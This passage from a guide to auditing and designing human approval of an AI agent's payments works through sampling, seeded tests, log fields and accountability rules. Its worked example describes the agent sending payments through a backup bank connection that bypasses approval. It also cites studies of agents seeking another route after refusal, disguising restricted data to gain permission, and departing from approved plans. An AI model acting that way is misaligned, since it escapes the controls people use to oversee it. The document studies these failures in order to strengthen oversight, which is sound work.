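Okafor's standing instruction from March does not count as authorisation for these payments. She and her deputy, Tom Reid, are the only approvers. The finance system's log has 2,409 approved payments of this kind, and every entry names either Okafor or Reid.

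The company claims that its log covers all these payments, that a person approved every one, and that the approvers reviewed them. It also makes the more modest claim that its approval control works well enough. Before looking at any records, the auditor and the company agree that "well enough" means no more than 5% of the payments lack a valid approval.

**Reconciling the records.** The company downloads the bank's file and gives it to the auditor. Since the finance department could have edited it, the auditor asks the bank to confirm the number of payments and their total value directly, and both agree. The auditor also reads the query that produced the log extract, to make sure that it did not leave out a supplier or a date. Comparing the two records in both directions gives this result:

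| Where the payment appears | Number |
|---|---|
| Both records, with the same amount and account | 2,396 |
| Log only: planted test items, which the company blocked after approval | 9 |
| Log only: payments that the bank rejected | 4 |
| Bank's file only: payments that staff made by hand on the bank's website | 4 |
| Bank's file only: payments sent with the agent's credential | 2 |

The last two payments were for £12,600 on 7 October and £10,450 on 20 October. The agent sent them through a backup connection to the bank that bypasses the finance system, so they never reached the log. The agent therefore made 2,398 payments above £10,000, and the claim that the log covers all of them is false.

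**Matching a sample to grants.** The team that runs the authorization server can look up only one grant at a time, so the auditor draws 60 of the 2,396 matched payments at random. For all 60, the auditor finds that the grant matches the payment, using the same comparison as for Hartwell, and that the agent could not have used the approver's passkey.

### What 60 clean payments prove

Suppose that a share *p* of the payments had no valid grant. The chance that 60 randomly chosen payments would all have one is

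(1 − *p*)⁶⁰

If *p* were 5%, this would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046, so the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of drawing a clean sample. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 4.9%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the logged payments lacked a valid approval. An auditor who finds no exceptions can estimate this limit quickly by dividing three by the sample size, which here also gives 5%.

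The true rate of unapproved payments may be zero, but the sample is also compatible with as many as 115 among the 2,396, worth at least £1.15 million. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor would need to test about 300 payments and find no exceptions. If the authorization server could export all its grants, a program could check every payment against them, and the auditor could use the sample only for questions that require judgement, such as what the approval screen displayed.

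The calculation also assumes that the auditor checked each payment correctly. According to the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, evaluating a sample deals only with how likely it is to contain a proportionate share of the errors, not with how the auditor treats them. If the auditor overlooked a wrong account number in one of the 60 payments, the 5% limit would be wrong.

### One exception and one missing record

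The auditor examines each of the two payments outside the log. The authorization server's records for 7 October are complete and contain no grant for £12,600, so nobody approved that payment in the way the policy requires.

This one payment refutes the claim that a person approved every payment. The sample could easily have missed it. A random sample of 60 from all 2,398 payments would have had about a 95% chance of including neither of the two. The PCAOB notes in AS 2201 that concluding a control is not working generally takes less evidence than concluding that it is. The difference is greatest when the claim allows no exceptions.

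The agent sent the 20 October payment at 14:10, but a storage fault destroyed the authorization server's records from 13:00 to 16:00 that day. Okafor or Reid may have approved the payment, or the agent may have sent it without requesting approval. As in Zhao's example of the lost log, the auditor should report that it cannot be determined whether the payment was authorised, rather than report a violation, and should report the lost records separately. Counting the payment as compliant would let a company improve its results by losing records.

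When calculating a rate, however, the auditor should count a missing record as a missing approval. Fieldguide, which sells software to auditors, describes a similar practice in tests of account balances, where an item that the auditor cannot test counts as a misstatement. If both payments outside the log lacked approval, and so did 115 of the others, the total would be 117 of 2,398, or 4.9%. This is just within the agreed limit of 5%, so the evidence supports the claim that the control works well enough, even though it refutes the claim that every payment was approved. The two conclusions are compatible because, as the PCAOB accepts, a control can be effective without working every time.

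If the sample of 60 had included the exception, the upper limit would have risen to 7.7%, and the auditor could not have said that the rate was below 5%. The evidence would not have shown that the control had failed either, because one in 60 is only 1.7%. An auditor who wants to allow for one exception and still report a rate below 5% needs a sample of 93, and has to choose that size in advance, because adding payments until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the 95% figure.

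A low rate is also not enough to clear the backup connection, which lets the agent send payments to the bank without approval. Under AS 2201, the severity of a weakness depends on whether an error could get through and how large it could be, whether or not one has occurred. The auditor should report the connection as a serious weakness even though the agent used it only twice, because the next payment could be for £500,000.

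### Testing the claim about review

The auditor first checks whether Okafor had time to review the payments she approved. Three experienced colleagues agree that nobody could compare an invoice with its purchase order and delivery note in less than two minutes. Okafor approved 1,900 of the 2,396 logged payments, which would take her about 63 hours at two minutes each. Her calendar has about 90 free hours over the quarter, so she could plausibly have reviewed them all.

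The number of approvals on a single day can still be more than one person could have reviewed. On Friday 30 October, Okafor approved 310 payments. The document system shows that she had opened the papers for 22 of them earlier in the week, which left 288 to review that day. She was in meetings for half the day and had four hours free, enough for 120 reviews. At least 168 payments therefore cannot have had the review the policy requires.

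This finding depends on the two-minute estimate. If 50 seconds were enough, she could have reviewed all 288 in four hours. The auditor should state the estimate and its source in the report so that Okafor can challenge it.

The company had also run a seeded test during the quarter, and placed 40 faulty payments in Okafor's queue. She rejected 31 of them, or 78%. Since 40 is a small number, the auditor puts a 95% range on each result:

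| Planted error | Rejected | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount differs from the purchase order | 15 of 15 | 100% | 78% to 100% |
| Duplicate invoice | 10 of 12 | 83% | 52% to 98% |
| New bank account | 6 of 13 | 46% | 19% to 75% |
| All errors | 31 of 40 | 78% | 62% to 89% |

Okafor clearly looks at at least some payments before approving them. She seems to compare amounts carefully, but she may miss most payments to a new bank account, the error a fraudster is most likely to exploit. The overall figure of 78% does not show this, and it would change if the company had planted a different mix of errors.

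None of the planted items appeared on 30 October, so the test doesn't measure how well Okafor did on her busiest day. The auditor can conclude that she usually catches wrong amounts on ordinary days, but the claim that the approvers reviewed every payment is false if the two-minute estimate is right. The auditor has no comparable evidence about Reid, because the company planted nothing in his queue.

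### Wording the conclusion

Many audit reports use "approved by" for attribution, authorisation and review alike, so readers take proof of the weakest finding as proof of the strongest. The auditor can avoid this by reporting the three findings separately and stating the limit of each. Suppose the Hartwell payment was among the 60 in the sample, and the records described in earlier sections exist.

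If the evidence shows only attribution:

> On 12 November 2026 at 14:32:07 UTC, the finance system released £18,400.00 to Hartwell Packaging. The request came from invoice-agent, acting for the account m.okafor. The bank's record shows the same amount and payee account. These records do not establish that Maria Okafor knew about the payment.

If it also shows authorisation:

> Maria Okafor approved the payment of £18,400.00 to Hartwell Packaging's account ending 6819 before its release. The authorization server, which a separate team runs, recorded the approval as grant g-8842, and the finance system's entry for the payment cites that grant. The approval required her passkey, which the agent could not use. This finding assumes nobody else had access to the passkey, and it does not establish that she examined the invoice.

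If it also shows review:

> Maria Okafor examined invoice 20417 before approving the payment. She opened it at 10:15 UTC that day, compared it with the purchase order, and asked the warehouse whether the packaging had arrived. The warehouse confirmed delivery at 11:40. The evidence shows that she checked the amount and the delivery, but it does not show whether she checked the payee's bank account.

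The third statement needs evidence about this payment. Okafor's results in the seeded test make it more credible that she checks amounts, but they cannot show that she checked this one.

A conclusion about the whole quarter should include the size of the sample, the limit it supports, and anything that remains unknown:

> All 60 payments in a random sample of the 2,396 logged payments had a valid approval. With 95% confidence, fewer than 5% of the logged payments lacked one. An unlogged payment of £12,600 on 7 October had no approval. We cannot determine whether anyone approved a payment of £10,450 on 20 October, because the authorization server's records for that time no longer exist.

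"No exceptions found" would be true of the sample, but a reader would probably take it to mean that every payment had an approval.

### Common errors

- Accepting a screenshot of the approval setting as proof that approvals occurred. It shows that the setting was on when someone took the screenshot. In the example, the setting was on all quarter, and the payment of 7 October bypassed it. The auditor needs the approvals themselves, along with the history of changes to the setting.
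- Drawing the sample from the log. A payment without an entry then has no chance of selection, however large the sample. The auditor should draw it from the bank's file, or from payments already reconciled with that file.
- Replacing a payment whose records are missing with one that is easier to check. The missing records may be the most important finding, and a sample made up only of well-documented payments will make the control look better than it is.
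- Projecting from payments chosen for a reason. If the auditor checks the 20 largest payments and finds an approval for each, this is good evidence about those 20. Under AS 1105, the auditor cannot extend the result to the rest.
- Inferring that the approvals work because no payment turned out to be wrong. The suppliers may simply have sent correct invoices. The PCAOB's staff remind auditors that they have to test a control directly.
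- Settling a conflict between two records by choosing the more official one, as the Post Office did with Horizon. AS 1105 requires the auditor to carry out whatever further work is needed to resolve the conflict, and to consider what it means for the rest of the audit.

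## Designing approvals and logs that can carry the proof

The auditor of Okafor's company could look up only one grant at a time, and had to estimate from Okafor's calendar whether she had time for her reviews. A company can spare its auditors much of this work by settling in advance which decisions people will make about an agent's actions and what the log will record about each one.

### Four ways to approve an agent's work

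A person can approve each action, approve a defined batch, or give standing authorisation within limits. The company can also let an automated check decide most cases and refer the doubtful ones to a person. Most companies will need more than one of these.

| Arrangement | What the log could truthfully record about the Hartwell payment | Actions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Okafor approved this amount to this account at 14:31 | Rare, costly or irreversible ones, such as the first payment to a new bank account |
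| Approval of a defined batch | Okafor approved a fixed list of 140 payments that included this one | Similar items that one person can compare on a list, such as a week's payments to regular suppliers |
| Standing authorisation | In March Okafor authorised payments of this kind, and software found this one within her limits | Frequent, low-value ones whose limits software can check exactly, such as reordering stock |
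| Automated check with referral | The check allowed this payment and nobody approved it, or the check referred it to Okafor and she approved it | Large numbers of varied actions that nobody could list in advance, such as an agent's commands on a developer's computer |

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. If the categories are too coarse, the system blocks safe actions, and if they are too fine, they need ongoing maintenance.

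### Approving each action

Approving actions one at a time can produce the most specific evidence, because each grant contains exact values. It also takes the most attention, and it fails when people approve without reading or when the prompt leaves out what they need to know.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second failure. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the user can't tell from the request that sending the file would break the instruction.

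The researchers asked 80 volunteers to decide on 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The values, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
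| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. It is uncertain whether rearranging it helped, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They were unpaid and had nothing of their own at stake, so the rates may differ at work.

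Each decision took about 17 seconds longer with the better screen than with the short description. That would add about nine hours over the 1,900 payments Okafor approved in the quarter.

A prompt can also let the approver change the request. Surapani and colleagues suggest letting the approver narrow the agent's permission or edit the values, as well as approve or refuse. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can similarly return control to a person, who can modify the action before it goes ahead. Edits are useful evidence of review, since someone who corrects an amount must have looked at it.

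### Approving a batch

Approving a batch takes less time per item, but the approver can miss one bad payment among 139 good ones. The company can reduce this risk by putting unusual items, such as new bank accounts, at the top of the list and asking for a separate approval of each.

The list also has to be final before the person approves it. If the agent can add a payment afterwards, the log will wrongly record that the person approved that payment. The grant should therefore contain a hash of the whole list, including every amount and account, and the log should record how many rows the screen displayed.

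### Standing authorisation

Standing authorisation saves time on each action, but someone has to write the limits carefully and keep them up to date. It fails when the limits are too broad or outlast the circumstances that justified them. The Mills Review, a 2026 report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), recommends that consumers be able to give agents "bounded, revocable, verifiable authority", according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. For Okafor, this would mean adding a monthly total and an expiry date to her £20,000 limit, and giving her a way to cancel it at once.

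People may also be reluctant to settle decisions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved every action, and another decided only the cases that an automated check referred to them. The rest first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

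| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Average time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Automated check with referral | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s, including setting the rules |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they left most decisions until later. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 and the other 15 ran automatically.

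Approving an unrequested action is not always a mistake, because the user may welcome the suggestion. The groups were also not fully random, since Yan recruited extra people only for the standing-rules group. Still, the result gives companies a reason not to count "ask" rules as standing authorisation. The log should record the later prompt as the decision.

Limits are safer when software can apply them exactly, as it can with "below £20,000". Yan also tested a language model that sorted agents' tools into categories. In a simulation, "never" rules based on the model's labels failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered.

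### An automated check that refers doubtful cases

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with its automated check than under the previous default. The engineers in the article still approve some work by hand, including changes to live infrastructure and messages to other people. Anthropic sells the product and chose the customers, so the article is better evidence of how companies divide approvals between people and the automated check than of how safe that division is.

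The arrangement can fail if the check allows a dangerous action, or correctly refers it to a person who approves it anyway. In Yan's experiment, the check referred all seven unrequested actions to every participant in its group, and the participants approved 46% of these referrals.

The log should also include refusals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for another route when the user denies a request. An investigator who sees only the approved action would not know whether the user had refused the same thing in another form a minute earlier.

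### Fewer, larger decisions

Six ten-minute decisions will often produce better evidence than 360 ten-second prompts, though both take an approver an hour. Someone who spends ten minutes on a decision is more likely to open documents, ask questions and make changes, all of which leave records. A larger decision can also reveal a combined effect that no single step would show, such as raw invoice rows reaching the auditor. Six decisions are also few enough for an investigator to examine closely.

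Many products already let the user approve the agent's plan before it starts, which is a larger decision than approving a single prompt. But people can approve plans just as carelessly. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them, or simply approving them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result.

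Felder and colleagues then built a tool that lists a plan's assumptions and lets the developer challenge or edit each one. In a test with 16 developers, participants spent longer on review with the tool than with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. More of their changes also concerned what the software should do and how to verify it. The tool may therefore improve the evidence of human authorisation, though it makes review slower.

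When people stop seeing individual actions, they may not notice that the Hartwell order was cancelled. One bad decision also does more harm, because an error in a standing limit can affect hundreds of payments before anyone finds it. The agent also might not do what the person approved. Felder and colleagues cite a study of 16,991 coding-agent runs in which the agents often departed from the plans they were given.

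A company can recover part of this loss by checking the results. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how the coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. Software could compare each payment with the approved plan, and a person could examine a random sample every week. The log should record these later checks separately from approvals, because nobody can authorise a payment by inspecting it after the bank has sent it.

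### A model log entry

Here is an entry for the Hartwell payment that an investigator could check, with Okafor approving it individually:

```
{
  "time": "2026-11-12T14:32:07Z",
  "action": "release_payment",
  "initiator": {
    "type": "software",
    "id": "invoice-agent",
    "version": "4.2",
    "session_started_by": "m.okafor"
  },
  "person": {
    "account": "m.okafor",
    "step": "approved this payment with a passkey"
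  },
  "grant": "g-8842",
  "approved": {
    "payee_account": "ending 6819",
    "amount": "18400.00 GBP",
    "invoice": "20417"
  },
  "released": {
    "payee_account": "ending 6819",
    "amount": "18400.00 GBP",
    "invoice": "20417"
  },
  "displayed": {
    "screen_copy": "s-20931",
    "opened": "2026-11-12T14:30:41Z",
    "decided": "2026-11-12T14:31:20Z"
  },
  "rule": "payments-over-10000, version 3",
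  "bank_reference": "P-301"
}
```

| Field | Why it is there | Where the value should come from |
|---|---|---|
| initiator | It separates software's actions from a person's. The version matters because an agent can change while its name stays the same. | The access token and the register of agents |
| person | It states which step the person took, so that a reader does not have to guess from a name. | The authorization server |
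| grant | It leads to the original approval, in a system the agent cannot alter. | The authorization server |
| approved, released | A reader can compare them and see any change made after the approval. | The grant for the approved values, and the payment instruction for those released |
| displayed | It shows what the person could have seen, and the longest she could have looked at it on that screen. | The approval app, which the agent must not control |
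| rule | An investigator can apply the policy in force that day, even if the company has since rewritten it. | The finance system |
| bank_reference | It identifies the same payment in a record outside the company's control. | The bank, or a reference that appears on its statement |

If the agent fills in all these fields itself, the entry is longer but proves no more than the original five fields. If the bank issues its reference only after the payment, the finance system can record it in a linked entry and leave the first entry unchanged.

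From "session_started_by", an investigator can also see that Okafor approved her own agent's payment, which would breach a two-person rule.

The entry's fields depend on the approval arrangement. For a batch, the entry needs the identifier of the fixed list and the payment's position in it. Under a standing authorisation, "step" would read "set the limits in March", "displayed" would be empty, and the entry would also need the running total. If an automated check allowed the payment, the entry should give the check's version and result, and the software should leave "person" empty rather than enter the account holder's name.

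There is deliberately no "reviewed: yes" field. Software could fill it in automatically, and even if Okafor filled it in herself, that would prove only that she had ticked a box. A signature would not help either, since Surapani and colleagues conclude that more cryptography cannot prove what a person intended.

### Naming a responsible manager

A company may also want to record who is responsible for the agent as a whole. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, for example, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. The statement records that responsibility without implying that the manager approved each action.

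If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can act against the manager, whether or not the manager saw the transaction. But the regulator has to prove that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The law firm Doyle Clayton summarises a separate conduct rule that requires senior managers to take reasonable steps over the running of the business they are responsible for. PA Consulting points out that the regime has never required them to perform every activity personally.

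If a bank used an agent like Okafor's, most of the evidence about the senior manager would be outside the payment log, in records of who chose the limits, what tests the manager asked for and how the manager responded to the results. If a seeded test showed that approvers caught only 6 of 13 changed bank accounts, a manager who read the result and did nothing would have difficulty showing that they took reasonable steps.

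In 2023, for example, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 over the bank's failed 2018 move to a new computer system. It found that he had not made sure TSB got enough assurance from its main supplier that the supplier was ready. The supplier's written confirmation was not enough, much as a sign-off alone does not satisfy an auditor.

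How the test applies to AI is less clear. When Addleshaw Goddard described the difficulty, firms had only general guidance and enforcement cases that mostly predated AI. In January 2026, according to Ropes & Gray, a committee of MPs asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year. On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, including on governance and accountability (LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026)). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the examples reveal little about what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). In an update on AI agents on 24 November, the FCA reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026)).

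The details of the regime may also change. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes a bill that would repeal the detailed legal requirements for statements of responsibilities and leave more to the regulators' own rules.

### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the nearest human will be blamed for the failures of an automated system that the person barely controlled. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". She argues that the person absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

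One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close a valve. The valve was stuck open, but the operators believed it had closed. Much of the early blame still fell on the operators.

Okafor could end up in the same position. Suppose her employer asks her to approve 140 payments at a time on a screen that leaves out account numbers, and one payment goes to a fraudster. The log names her as the approver, but not the people who designed the screen, set her workload or decided to connect the agent to the bank.

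Elish is right that the name closest to an action can attract blame regardless of how much that person could have done. The Senior Managers Regime rightly requires someone with the power to change a system to answer for it, even if nobody reviewed a particular action. The two ideas are largely compatible because the regime places responsibility on the people who control budgets and staffing rather than the person at the keyboard.

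They conflict if the senior manager does not control the system either. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports complaints that holding managers accountable for AI they do not fully understand is unduly burdensome. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to understand the AI. This is persuasive if the manager could have demanded tests or refused to use the agent. It is less persuasive if a supplier withheld information about a fault, and the "reasonable steps" test ought to protect the manager then.

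A company can apply both ideas by keeping a register of who is accountable for each agent, who set its limits and who designed its approval screen. It should not copy the accountable manager's name into the log's "person" field. Before blaming an approver, it should ask whether she had the information, the time and the freedom to refuse.

### Monitoring the approvers

Some staff will object that recording what they saw, and for how long, puts them under surveillance. This objection is serious because viewing times linked to a named employee are personal data under the GDPR, and a manager could easily use them to rank staff by speed. Surapani and colleagues add that a complete log may contain private information about other people, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

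Using approval time as a target would also make it unreliable as evidence. If Okafor knows that the company questions any approval made in under two minutes, she can leave each screen open for two minutes while she answers email.

The company can limit the intrusion in several ways:

- It can record when the approval screen opened and when the approver decided, but not her keystrokes, her webcam or her other windows.
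- It can keep full records for high-risk actions and only a summary for the rest, an approach that Surapani and colleagues discuss.
- It can store screen copies separately, encrypt them, delete them after a fixed period, and open them only for a dispute or an audit sample.
- It can ban the use of viewing times in performance reviews.
- It can give approvers access to their own records, which subpostmasters often lacked when the Post Office accused them.

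These records can also protect the approver. If a screen copy shows that the account number was missing, Okafor has evidence that she could not have caught the fraud on that screen. Without the copy, the log has only her name. For a £20 stationery order, however, the record is probably not worth the intrusion.

### Workarounds

Another objection, supported by good evidence, is that extra steps push people to avoid the control altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had switched on a mode that allows every action without asking, to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Another 31 involved prompts that did not show what a command would do to the user's files.

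*Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than deliberate choice. A company should therefore be cautious about software that turns someone's past approvals into a standing rule. If Okafor approved 200 payments without reading them, a rule based on those approvals would keep approving payments she hadn't read.

The objection is a good reason to ask for approval less often and to save the demanding steps for actions that could do serious harm, but a weaker reason to drop approval for those actions. For such actions, the company can make the control hard to avoid by having the bank connection reject any payment without a valid grant. In the audit example, this would have stopped the £12,600 payment through the backup connection.

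Staff will still get around the approval step, for example by sharing a passkey or paying by hand on the bank's website. The company should count these cases every month and ask the staff involved why they did it. If the approval app was down, the company should fix it, but if each approval took five minutes, the approval step itself probably needs to change.
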